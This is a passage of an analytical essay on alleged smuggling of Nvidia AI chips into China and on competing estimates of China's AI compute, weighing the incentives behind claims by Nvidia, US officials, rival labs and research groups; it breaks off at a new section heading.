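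According to *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, a New York Times investigation carried by The Business Times, Huang argued in May 2025 that Nvidia's systems were too big to divert. He told reporters in Taipei that a Blackwell system weighs nearly two tonnes, so nobody would put one in a backpack. He had made a similar argument to members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee in a closed meeting that month, adding that smugglers would lose access to Nvidia's repairs and spare parts.

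The weight of a Blackwell rack has no bearing on H100s, which Nvidia's partners sold in far smaller servers, and heavy hardware can still cross a border. *Letter to Committee Chairs Convene Nvidia Chip Diversion Hearing* asks what Nvidia knew about the $1 billion of chips that the Financial Times reported smuggled into China, if the hardware is as hard to hide as Huang says. Nvidia may not have known about them, because it often sells through several layers of other companies and may never see the final buyer.

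Kessler, the head of BIS, contradicted Huang at a House hearing on 12 June 2025. When asked about diversion, he said it was happening. Nimitz Tech (2025), a newsletter that summarises hearings, also lists diversion among the continuing problems that BIS faced.

He was also asking for money at the hearing, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2025) had called to discuss the BIS budget. Axios (2025) reports that the administration wanted $303 million for BIS at a time of steep cuts elsewhere. Some of that would pay for enforcement staff, whom Congress is more likely to fund if it believes that smuggling is common. BIS still has this motive, since it asked in July 2026 to double its budget, according to Rep. Young Kim's office (2026).

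But Kessler's reply also hurt him, because he was admitting that restricted chips were getting past the agency he ran. David Peters, who runs enforcement at BIS, made the same admission at a later hearing. "Simply put, yes, there is chip smuggling, it is going on," he said, according to Lokmat Times.

Court cases have since supported Kessler and Peters. Quartz (2026) lists US prosecutions over the alleged export of $160 million worth of H100s and H200s and the alleged diversion of another $510 million worth of products. In the $160 million case, the owner of a Texas company pleaded guilty in October 2025. At $30,000 a chip, it covers about 5,300 chips, including some that the smugglers only tried to export. The offences ran from October 2024 to May 2025, so some diversion was already happening when Huang said there was no evidence of any.

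Prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people in August 2026 in a case involving 74 servers with Blackwell chips, worth nearly $40 million, according to The Business Times. One of the nine worked for Nvidia. The charges are still allegations.

Huang changed his account on 3 December 2026, when he told the Senate Banking Committee under oath, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) calls this his first acknowledgement that smugglers had taken Nvidia's advanced AI chips to China. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that he maintained Nvidia had never knowingly diverted chips and blamed a supply chain too complicated to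 track. His admission, which included no number, went against Nvidia's interest, but by then it would have been hard to say anything else.

So Huang's 2025 statement left people with the wrong impression, whatever he knew. According to Tom's Hardware, a group of senators went further and said his denials "were not simply wrong in hindsight", because press reports had contradicted them at the time. Singaporean police had also arrested three men in February 2025 on suspicion of lying about where Nvidia equipment was going. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records that Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of lying in her opening statement. The committee has made no such finding.

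A claim of "no evidence" of diversion is also weak evidence against it unless someone has looked for it. Suppose an official thinks it 50% likely that a customer is diverting chips. A clean result from Nvidia's checks should lower that estimate to 9% if the checks would catch 90% of diverters, but only to 44% if they would catch 20%.

Nvidia's checks were probably closer to the weaker kind. The Business Times reports that about three dozen of its 42,000 employees worked on trade compliance. Gregory Allen, the chip-controls expert who criticised Nvidia's report on Huawei, says Nvidia executives told him in spring 2025 that their procedures made smuggling impossible. The Korea Times reports that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, told House members he was not in charge of compliance, although Huang had said he was. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports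 that Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, compared Nvidia's controls with those of a video game chip company. The accounts of what Teter said come from lawmakers describing a closed session, and no transcript is public.

### Megaspeed and Nvidia's credibility

Megaspeed was one of Nvidia's biggest customers in Southeast Asia. It rented out Nvidia chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal. American investigators suspect that it also sent some chips to China, and Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling any, according to Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*

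The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* reports that the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its records on Megaspeed in May 2025. This request about possible diversion came in the same month that Huang said there was no evidence of any. It is unclear which came first, and an inquiry doesn't prove an offence, but the request should have made Nvidia more cautious about repeating the claim.

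Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list in June 2025. Nvidia's lawyer later told a White House official that it had cut the company off, but Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after the ban (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). The Business Times reported more than $800 million over eight months. The two figures probably cover much the same shipments, so they shouldn't be added together. Other companies could have supplied equipment they had already bought, so the imports don't prove that Nvidia kept selling to Megaspeed. The New York Times still concluded that Nvidia had at times ignored its own list. It also found a travel schedule that listed two meetings between Huang and Megaspeed in July 2025, but could not establish whether they took place.

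Nvidia's audit of Megaspeed is harder to explain. Bloomberg had traced imports of at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia looked for them in late 2025 at the government's request, it found about 86,000 but not the other 50,000. It later said that visits to more warehouses had accounted for "substantially" all of them, but didn't give a number. According to Grunewald, Huang said that Nvidia had "counted every one". Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers.

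Huang gave a less reassuring account in the Senate, saying that Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's inspections and that "we got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes". According to The Korea Times, he added that Teter then put the company on the no-sell list. That would place the obstruction before June 2025 and the full count after it, so both statements could be true if Nvidia inspected Megaspeed more than once. Nvidia could settle this by publishing how many chips it found at each site and when.

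The 50,000 missing chips are unrelated to the 50,000 attributed to DeepSeek. A chip that an auditor can't find could just as easily be in a warehouse in Malaysia as in one in Shanghai.

Sources also differ on what a reported $7.5 billion in Nvidia purchases refers to. Grunewald cites a report that Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive who is not related to Jensen Huang, helped arrange at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia shipments through Chinese companies. He notes that nobody knows how much these shipments overlap with Megaspeed's purchases. ChinaTalk gives $7.5 billion as the amount Megaspeed itself reportedly bought, 63% more than the $4.6 billion Bloomberg counted.

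By early December 2026, the Justice Department had an open criminal investigation, but no court had ruled on Megaspeed's conduct. The Commerce Department had blacklisted the company in November, citing concerns about diversion (Shilov, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*). Jensen Huang told senators that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed and was still investigating.

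His statements about Megaspeed carry less weight because he had a private reason, on top of Nvidia's commercial one, to think well of this customer. He has acknowledged a personal relationship with Alice Huang that he did not report to Nvidia's board or the government. That conflict of interest doesn't show that he knew of any diversion. Tom's Guide's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling* notes that US officials also suspect her of ties to Chinese intelligence, though nobody has publicly proven this.

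Huang resigned on 12 November 2026. Nvidia's board at first rejected his offer to return, then reinstated him as president and chief executive on 23 November, according to Marketplace's *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO and chairman* (2026). Despite that headline, Harvey Jones remains chair of the board. Huang was therefore head of the company whose licences were at stake when he testified in December. Business Today's *NVIDIA reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO after board review* reports that outside lawyers are still examining whether a foreign intelligence service targeted Huang, and that the board has set up a committee on export controls.

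### Accusations against DeepSeek and Moonshot

In December 2025 The Information reported, citing six unnamed people, that DeepSeek had obtained several thousand Blackwell chips. Nvidia replied that it had seen nothing to substantiate the smuggling scheme described in the report, that such smuggling "seems far-fetched", and that it followed up every tip (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports*). The reply addressed one method of getting chips into China, so it could be accurate even if DeepSeek had obtained Blackwells another way.

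Evidence has since weakened the general claim that Blackwell systems were too big to smuggle. In November 2026 Bloomberg found loan documents that place a GB300 rack in a Shanghai data centre, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. The documents do not connect the rack to DeepSeek.

American officials have also accused DeepSeek and Moonshot, and these are the main public accusations.

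| Date | Who spoke | Accusation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Howard Lutnick, at his confirmation hearing | DeepSeek got around the controls on Nvidia's chips | Nvidia had said two days earlier that DeepSeek's work complied with them |
| June 2025 | Unnamed State Department official, to Reuters | DeepSeek had large volumes of H100s | Nvidia said DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s |
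| February 2026 | Unnamed senior administration official | DeepSeek trained its next model on Blackwells | Nvidia declined to comment; DeepSeek did not immediately reply; China's embassy objected to politicising trade |
| July 2026 | Michael Kratsios, on X | Moonshot acquired servers with GB300s, and used GB300s in Thailand | Moonshot and Nvidia did not reply; the embassy called his comments "entirely unfounded" |

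None of the four officials published evidence. The two who gave their names risked some embarrassment if they were wrong. Unnamed officials risk less, and readers can't tell which faction in the government they speak for.

The February accusation came while the administration was deciding whether DeepSeek could buy H200s, so an official who wanted to stop the sale would have had a reason to talk to a reporter. According to Deccan Herald's *China’s DeepSeek Trains AI on Nvidia Blackwell Chip Despite US Export Ban*, the official who made it thought the Blackwells were probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia but would not say how the government knew. The official also expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs that it had used American chips. This made the accusation difficult to disprove, because finding no such signs would also be consistent with it.

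In November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, analyzed Chinese models and found apparent traces of Blackwells in DeepSeek's work. This supports the official's claim about the type of chip but not the claim about Inner Mongolia, because DeepSeek could have rented Blackwells abroad, which ChinaTalk lists as one of the two ways a Chinese lab can get them. DeepSeek's legal position depends on where the chips were, which is unknown.

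Kratsios combined two such claims in one post. A Chinese company needed a licence to own GB300s anywhere in the world, but in July 2026 many lawyers thought it could rent them in Thailand without one. He said only that Moonshot had "likely" used the chips to train its models. ChinaTechNews.com's headline, *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), omitted "likely" and presented the accusation as a fact about Moonshot's newest model. According to Stan's *White House* (2026), Huang disagreed with Kratsios.

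Later evidence partly supports Kratsios. In November, Bloomberg reported on Chinese financing documents that describe Moonshot as renting restricted Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor. Grunewald notes that Moonshot disputes the documents. If they are right, Moonshot used these servers but did not own them, so "acquired" was at best a loose description. DePue also found apparent Blackwell traces in Moonshot's models, though again he couldn't tell where the chips were.

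The embassy's denial is weak evidence, because its spokesperson would probably have rejected the accusation whether or not it was true. AsiaOne's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable* quotes him mostly on intellectual property. In February the embassy complained about American policy without saying whether DeepSeek had the chips. That omission is not a confession, since an embassy may not know what a private company owns.

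The lack of a US accusation is also weak evidence that a company has done nothing wrong. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that a panel of US agencies had approved putting DeepSeek on the trade blacklist by June 2026, but that the administration held off to avoid upsetting Beijing. The administration publicly accused Moonshot a month later, days after Moonshot released a model that the company said approached Anthropic's best. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the same day that he was considering sanctions. The timing could mean that the administration had new evidence or that Moonshot had become a more serious competitor.

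### Rival labs and short sellers

Anthropic and OpenAI lose customers when Chinese labs offer nearly equal models at much lower prices, so both gain if Washington believes those labs cheated. In February 2026, both companies complained of distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fake accounts to draw more than 16 million exchanges from its Claude model, and OpenAI warned lawmakers about DeepSeek. AsiaOne reports these complaints alongside Kratsios's claims about chips, but complaints about distillation are not evidence of what hardware a lab has.

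If Anthropic's complaint that Moonshot distilled Claude is right, estimates of Moonshot's Blackwells based on the quality of its model should be lower, because a lab that learned a good deal from Claude would have needed less computing power of its own to reach the same standard. Kratsios accused Moonshot of both distilling Claude and using restricted chips. His distillation claim may have come from Anthropic, and only Anthropic can see the account records, so his agreement with Anthropic is weak confirmation.

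In April 2025, while calling for stricter export rules, Anthropic also cited two colourful smuggling cases, which Nvidia dismissed as "tall tales". Customs officers had in fact recorded both. But together the cases involved a few hundred computer parts and no large AI systems, so Nvidia was right that they were a poor guide to how AI chips reach China in bulk.

Nvidia is not neutral about Chinese models either. It has signed open letters against restrictions on open models, and Singh explains in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that American companies running Chinese models still need hardware. If Washington banned Moonshot's models over smuggled chips, Nvidia could lose some of that demand. Huang's disagreement with Kratsios therefore needs as much checking as Anthropic's complaints.

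Huang's claims are still worth considering because he knows more than any senator about where Nvidia first sold its chips. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, skipped a meeting with him in December 2025 because he did not consider him "an objective, credible source" on selling chips to China, according to Fortune (2025). Kennedy was sensible to look elsewhere for advice, but the better response was to question Huang under oath, as the committee did a year later.

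Short sellers gain from bad news about Nvidia more directly than any lab. They borrow shares, sell them and hope to buy them back at a lower price. Some, such as the American firm Culper Research, also publish critical reports on the companies they bet against. Nvidia's shares fell by as much as 2.6% on the day of the report about the GB300 rack in Shanghai, according to The Straits Times. A $10 million short position could have gained up to $260,000 that day. A short seller can profit before anyone has checked its claim, but it also has a reason to look for real documents, because a false report can bring lawsuits and investors may ignore its next one. A serial number or customs record in its report is therefore worth checking, but its estimate of the total number of smuggled chips deserves much less trust.

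## Independent estimates of China's total compute

Several research groups that don't sell chips have tried to estimate China's compute from outside. Some count the chips that arrive by each route and add up the results. Others infer the total from the AI services that Chinese companies run, or list every large computing cluster they can find.

All of the independent estimates still depend on interested parties for some of their numbers. Figures for legal imports come mostly from Nvidia's accounts. For domestic chips, analysts have to choose among figures for Huawei's output that differ fivefold. Estimates of smuggling draw on prosecutors' allegations, dealers' conversations with reporters and Nvidia's search for Megaspeed's chips. Even a count of AI services starts from figures that DeepSeek and OpenAI chose to publish.

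### Epoch AI's model of smuggling

By the end of 2025, prosecutors and journalists had alleged that nearly 300,000 H100e of Nvidia chips were diverted or disappeared. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) starts from these allegations and estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by then, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Two of the twelve cases make up about nine-tenths of the alleged total. In the larger one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the American server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company that sent them on to China. Epoch AI converts this to about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e. The second case involves 50,000 chips that Nvidia at first failed to find at Megaspeed, which count as 111,000 H100e because most were probably Blackwells. The other ten cases, one of which involves only six chips, total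 about 30,000 H100e.

Some of these chips may never have reached China. The Supermicro indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth of servers there, although prosecutors wrote that most of the servers went to China. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth reached China. For Megaspeed, it assumes between zero and 50,000 chips. It then applies a general discount for false or exaggerated allegations, treating about 80% of the reported volume as accurate.

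The last adjustment raises the estimate. Epoch AI assumes that only about 25% of diverted compute has come to light, so it divides by 0.25. In simplified form:

smuggled compute = alleged compute that reached China × accuracy ÷ detection rate

At the middle of each range, Supermicro contributes 106,000 H100e, Megaspeed 55,000 and the other cases 30,000, or 191,000 in all. So:

191,000 × 0.80 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000 H100e

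Epoch AI instead uses a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws each uncertain value at random from its range. The simulation gives a median of 530,000 and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The detection rate alone could account for nearly all of that spread. The simplified calculation gives 190,000 H100e with a rate of 80% and 1.5 million with a rate of 10%. (Epoch AI gives its range as 10–80% in the main text but 10–60% in a note.) Nobody has measured the rate for smuggled chips. Epoch AI based its guess partly on the detection rates it uses for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It expects a higher rate for chips than for some other smuggled goods because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments.

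Large schemes are probably easier to detect than small ones, though, and two large schemes make up most of the known total. Dividing that total by 25% assumes that smugglers moved three times that volume undetected. This is possible, but those chips would be worth many billions of dollars.

Epoch AI made a second estimate by multiplying the number of dealers selling restricted chips in China by the number of chips each sells, a method it took from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertise and some talk to reporters. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in July 2024 but spoke to only 25 of them. A month later, the New York Times found nearly 100 shops but spoke to only 11. For 2024, Epoch AI used ranges of 38 to 150 dealers and 204 to 12,000 chips a year for each. The geometric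 midpoints of those ranges are about 75 dealers and 1,560 chips, which multiply to about 118,000 chips.

Dealers looking for customers have a reason to exaggerate their sales. Reporters saw some contracts and photographs, but these can't establish the volume of the whole market. For the months in 2025 when the US government blocked H20 sales, Epoch AI raised the upper limit per dealer because the Financial Times had reported that one company, Gate of the Era, moved almost $400 million worth of chips. Epoch AI also added an allowance for chips that never pass through a dealer. The resulting median estimate is 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

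Epoch AI combined the two estimates by averaging random draws from both, giving more weight to the one from diversion cases. Averaging narrows the interval because errors in the two estimates partly cancel out, but this works fully only if the errors are unrelated. Five cases appear in both lists of evidence, and nobody knows how many of the chips reported by the Financial Times came from the alleged Supermicro scheme, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

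### ChinaTalk's two counts

ChinaTalk published two estimates of the total compute available to China on consecutive days in April 2026. Aqib Zakaria counted chips and estimated 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Nick Corvino also estimated 2.8 million, by counting workloads. ChinaTalk says the two did not compare numbers until both had finished, and that the match "suggests we may be on the right track".

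Corvino estimated that Chinese AI services keep the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running around the clock. The largest item is business customers, at 50,000 H100e. For this he began with an OpenAI report that about 200 of its business customers each used more than a trillion tokens a year and about 9,000 used more than 10 billion. He expects one H100e to process 0.8 million tokens an hour, so these customers need at least:

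(200 × 10¹² + 9,000 × 10¹⁰) ÷ (0.8 million × 8,760 hours) ≈ 41,000 H100e

He then added Microsoft, Anthropic, Google and others, partly by judging how well their business products were doing, and estimated China's total as 40% of the American total. The 50,000 H100e for China therefore implies about 125,000 for the United States, two-thirds of which does not come from OpenAI's figures. ChinaTalk is least sure of the 45,000 H100e for surveillance, military and industrial uses. By contrast, about 300 million casual users need only about 1,000 H100e.

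Corvino assumed that chips serving users run at 55% of capacity, so a workload that would fully occupy 237,000 chips requires about 431,000 installed ones.

To estimate training compute, he started with the 2.788 million GPU-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3 and raised the figure by half, because he thinks Chinese labs gain from understating their compute. He used this figure and other assumptions to estimate a national total of 298 million H100e-hours a year for training. If training clusters run for four months a year at 80% utilisation, each chip supplies 2,336 hours a year, so China needs about 128,000 H100e.

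The upward adjustment of one half has little support. DeepSeek's reported hours fit the size of its model and the amount of text it was trained on, and Corvino allows separately for experiments and failed runs. Removing the adjustment would lower the training cluster to no less than 85,000 H100e and the final total to about 2.6 million, so this guess about DeepSeek's honesty changes the national total by at most 8%.

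The choice of fleet utilisation matters far more. Services and training together need about 558,000 H100e, which is only a fifth of the published total. To get from one to the other, ChinaTalk assumes that China uses just 20% of its whole fleet, and gives a plausible range of 10–30%:

558,000 ÷ 0.10 ≈ 5.6 million H100e

558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million H100e

558,000 ÷ 0.30 ≈ 1.9 million H100e

Any supply count between 1.9 and 5.6 million would thus have matched the demand count at some utilisation rate that Corvino considered plausible. He based the 20% rate he chose on conversations and the range others commonly propose. He may well have chosen it without thinking of Zakaria's number, but the match is weak evidence that either total is right.

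The meaning of the 20% is also unclear. ChinaTalk defines it as the share of the fleet operating at a given moment, but the 558,000 already includes idle chips, because the inference chips sit partly idle and the training cluster stops for eight months of the year. On average, only 237,000 H100e would be running for services and 34,000 for training (298 million H100e-hours ÷ 8,760 hours in a year). Dividing their sum, 271,000, by 20% gives 1.4 million H100e, half the published total.

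The published calculation works if 20% is the share of chips in regular service, with the rest in storage, in transit or not yet connected. But then reports that Chinese data centres use only 20–30% of their capacity don't support the 20% figure, because those reports are about chips already in data centres. The figure is also unlikely to apply to chips rented abroad, because few companies would keep paying for so much idle capacity.

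Corvino warned that his method was less precise than Zakaria's and that both might contain errors that happened to cancel out. His most useful result may be the estimate of 558,000 H100e, since China could hardly run the services he lists with much less compute.

### Rented chips and the Institute for Progress

In October 2026 the Institute for Progress estimated China's compute at 4.6 million H100e for 2026 and projected 8.8 million for 2027, according to ServerNews, a Russian technology site citing the South China Morning Post. Remote access accounted for about 1 million of the 2026 figure and 2.8 million of the 2027 figure. The institute expected American-designed chips to provide about 65% of the 2027 total, whether Chinese companies bought, smuggled or rented them.

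Rented compute is the hardest part to check. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts it between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The upper figure is an estimate of the most China could physically rent, based on the cloud capacity left after American labs have rented theirs. The true amount is probably near the lower figure if press reports of Chinese rentals are accurate. The same analysis reports ChinaTalk's April estimate as about 1 million H100e.

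In April, ChinaTalk put remote access at over a third of China's compute, but in November, using a new model, it put the share at roughly a fifth. The new model has about 1.2 million H100e in rented clusters large enough for frontier training. If that is about a fifth of the total, the total is around 6 million H100e, more than twice the April figure. The rented amount did not fall, but its share did because ChinaTalk's estimate of all other compute grew much faster.

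ChinaTalk probably also lowered its estimate of how much Chinese firms were renting at the start of the year. It reads Epoch AI's data as showing that sites in Johor, Malaysia, and Batam, Indonesia, whose tenants are probably Chinese, added about 0.7 million H100e between January and October 2026. If Chinese firms had been renting 1 million in early 2026, that growth should have taken them well past 1.2 million.

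ChinaTalk also changed its view of what rented chips are good for. In April it wrote that latency, the delay in sending data over long distances, would probably prevent Chinese firms from using them for large training runs. A reader commented that latency between China and a foreign data centre shouldn't matter for training, since the chips that need fast links are in the same place. In November ChinaTalk counted rented clusters as a third of the compute that China can use to train its most advanced models. The reader seems to have been right. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* describes four Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives, planning to train a model on rented servers and fly home with it.

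80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, also repeats the Institute for Progress's result that the United States has 16 times China's AI computing power. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes this as a comparison between the top American labs and Chinese labs, including the compute that the Chinese labs rent. The ratio is unlikely to hold for the two countries as a whole, because the United States would then have about 74 million H100e (16 times 4.6 million), roughly the whole world's capacity at the end of 2026. Epoch AI calculates that its estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e is about 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, which implies a stock of 22 million. According to Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, world capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year, which would bring it to 73 million by the end of 2026.

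### Differences in date and scope

The table orders the estimates by the date they describe. It includes a Chinese count from *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026), a report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa on a computing conference in Hunan.

| Estimate | Published | Scope | Figure | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | April 2026 | Smuggled chips only, through 2025 | 660,000 H100e | 290,000–1.6 million (90%) |
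| ChinaTalk, supply | April 2026 | All four routes | 2.8 million H100e | 1.8–4.8 million (90%) |
| ChinaTalk, demand | April 2026 | Chips needed for services and training, scaled up to the whole fleet | 2.8 million H100e | 1.9–5.6 million (from utilisation alone) |
| Chinese count, from 24 Chasa | Autumn 2026 | AI computing capacity in China, end of September 2026 | 2,592 exaflops, or about 2.6 million H100e | None reported |
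| ChinaTalk, new model | November 2026 | Rented clusters fit for frontier training | 1.2 million H100e | None; "illustrative" |
| Institute for Progress, from ServerNews | October 2026 | All four routes, 2026 | 4.6 million H100e | None reported |
| Institute for Progress, from ServerNews | October 2026 | All four routes, 2027 | 8.8 million H100e | None reported |

Most of the gap between ChinaTalk's count of 2.8 million H100e and the Institute for Progress's estimate of 4.6 million could be because they are for different dates. The institute expects China's compute to grow 1.9-fold in a year. At that pace, 2.8 million would become 4.6 million in about nine months, roughly the time from ChinaTalk's April count to the end of 2026. ChinaTalk's new model implies a total of about 6 million, which is 30% above the institute's figure for almost the same time, so dates don't explain that difference.

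Epoch AI says smuggled chips were about a third of China's compute, while ChinaTalk puts them at about a sixth. Much of the difference arises because Epoch AI leaves out rented chips, so its total is only about 2 million H100e. Without rented chips, ChinaTalk's total would be 1.8 million H100e and the smuggled share a quarter. The remaining gap comes mainly from Epoch AI's higher estimate of smuggling.

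*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) attributes to China 15% of the total performance in a dataset of large AI clusters. This is close to ChinaTalk's figure of 14% (2.8 million out of a world stock of 20 million), but the 15% is a share of the dataset, not of the world stock. The dataset can only include clusters that its compilers found, and an operator with restricted chips has good reason to hide them.

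The H100e equivalent of the Chinese count assumes 16-bit precision. Like the equivalent for the ministry's 2025 total, it is too high if operators reported Nvidia's doubled speeds. The research firm IDC and Inspur, a Chinese company that sells servers and so gains when customers expect demand to soar, projected 2,576.5 exaflops for 2026, according to Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*. The Chinese count had already passed that level in September.

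Future counts may need a category for graphics cards normally used for gaming and design. 80,000 Hours reports that Chinese firms bought more than a million such Nvidia cards in 2026 to use for AI. The cards fall just below the American export limits, and ChinaTalk's April list of legal imports does not include them.

### Shared inputs

The estimates are only partly independent, because some reuse figures or methods from others. ChinaTalk took its figures for legal imports from Epoch AI, so its estimate of 460,000 H100e can't confirm Epoch AI's sales data. ChinaTalk also took its 2024 smuggling figure from CNAS and ran a similar simulation for 2025. Epoch AI's estimate from dealers also follows CNAS. If China had only half as many dealers in 2024 as CNAS assumed, all three smuggling estimates would be too high for that year, but Epoch AI's estimate from diversion cases would be unaffected.

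Some people also contributed to more than one estimate. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist wrote the CNAS estimate, and Epoch AI thanks both of them, along with Zakaria of ChinaTalk, for feedback on its own. Fist also co-wrote the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*. Experts in a small field naturally read each other's drafts, which catches mistakes but also makes them more likely to settle on the same assumptions.

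Estimates that reuse each other's figures can also spread errors. CNAS estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and ChinaTalk counted them as 140,000 H100e because it assumed that they were mostly H100s and H200s. According to Epoch AI, CNAS had assumed that about a third were the much weaker A100s, which would reduce the total to about 103,000 H100e. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the number of chips, but anyone who cites ChinaTalk's cumulative total of 452,000 H100e repeats the error.

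Epoch AI's count of smuggled chips through 2025 is 23% higher than the combined CNAS and ChinaTalk count, but its H100e total is 47% higher, so about half the disagreement is over which chips people smuggled. Epoch AI thinks Blackwells made up about half of the 2025 total, citing the Supermicro indictment, the Megaspeed chips and the Financial Times' finding that the B200 was the most sought-after model. It has better evidence for the Blackwell share than for the detection rate.

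The estimates of rented compute also overlap, because ChinaTalk's new model uses Epoch AI's data on data centres. Three sites in Johor hold about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites with probable Chinese tenants, so a mistake about who rents them would affect both groups' estimates.

### The estimators' own interests

None of these groups sells chips, but several want tighter controls. ChinaTalk used its April count to call for rules requiring cloud companies to identify their customers. In November it welcomed the remote-access rule as a landmark and pressed the Commerce Department to enforce it. According to ServerNews, the Institute for Progress called for tighter limits on remote access, smuggling and legal sales alongside its October figures. In its December 2025 paper on Hopper chips, the institute had warned that exporting them in volume would give China better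 chips than Chinese companies could make.

Epoch AI's smuggling report recommends no policy. Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI* says the organisation received $4.1 million in 2025 from Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker that funds work on AI risks. Many people who worry about those risks favour chip controls, but that is not evidence that a funder influenced any estimate. CNAS says that it takes no institutional positions on policy, that its publications reflect only their authors' views, and that it names its donors every year.

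These groups also benefit from attention, and a surprising total attracts more of it than an admission that nobody knows the figure. ChinaTalk still acknowledged the uncertainty, writing that it would be shocked if its total were accurate to much better than an order of magnitude.

Independent analysts' best answer to suspicions of bias is that others can check their work. CNAS and ChinaTalk published the code for their smuggling estimates, Epoch AI lists the ranges it used, and Corvino asked readers to find flaws in his calculation. Nvidia offered nothing comparable for its claim that Huawei could supply the world. With this material, readers can find arithmetic errors or change an assumption, but they can't learn what share of smuggling goes undetected. An analyst with a strong opinion could publish all the code and still pick a convenient value within a defensible range, and no one could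 prove bias.

### Interests in the parts and the total

The estimates vary more in their parts than in their totals. ChinaTalk's new model and the Institute for Progress differ by about 30% on China's total compute for late 2026. Epoch AI and ChinaTalk differ by nearly 50% on smuggling, and the public figures for Huawei's 2025 output differ fivefold. Both honest errors and distortion by interested sources would produce this pattern, so the better test for distortion is whether each source errs in the direction that suits its interests.

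Estimates of domestic chip output do match their sources' interests. Nvidia gave the highest figure for Huawei's 2025 output, and McGuire, who wants the controls to stay, thought the likely number was less than half that. The Institute for Progress estimate that Feith cited puts Huawei's 2026 output at 1–2% of the American total. Epoch AI's figure is a little under 3% after applying McGuire's allowance for Google's chips. The institute's estimate is lower, as its policy position would predict, but analysts with no stake in the policy might differ by as much.

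Estimates of smuggling don't follow this pattern. ChinaTalk's figure is about a third lower than Epoch AI's, even though ChinaTalk openly argues for stricter rules and so might be expected to give the higher estimate. Sellers have given no total to compare.

The evidence on whether incentives skew estimates of rented chips is mixed. ChinaTalk lowered the estimated remote share of China's compute to a fifth in the same article in which it praised the rule against remote access, although a larger share would have made the rule look more valuable. But the article estimates how much the rule will slow China down using the remote share of frontier-usable compute, which it puts at a third. Both shares may be correct, but a campaigner for the rule would quote the larger one.

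The Institute for Progress did not play down Chinese chips in its forecast either. If 65% of the 8.8 million H100e it forecasts for 2027 comes from American designs, Chinese designs supply about 3.1 million, which is more than ChinaTalk counted from all four routes in April 2026.

Almost all these estimators are American and sympathetic to export controls, so they could share a bias that comparing their estimates would not reveal. The Chinese count is the main exception, because Beijing opposes the controls and likes to show that China can manage without American chips. That count of 2.6 million H100e would grow to about 3.3 million by the end of 2026 at the 146% annual rate that 24 Chasa reports. This is close to the Institute for Progress total of about 3.6 million, which excludes rented chips. The Chinese count could still be too high if operators reported doubled speeds, or too low if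 owners of smuggled chips did not report them.

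## Evidence from model files, trade records and chip tracking

The estimates so far rely on figures that owners, sellers and governments chose to release. Other evidence comes from files and records that people made for purposes other than reporting how much compute China has. For example, labs release models so that others can use them, and customs offices log servers to charge the right duty.

### Traces of Blackwell in published models

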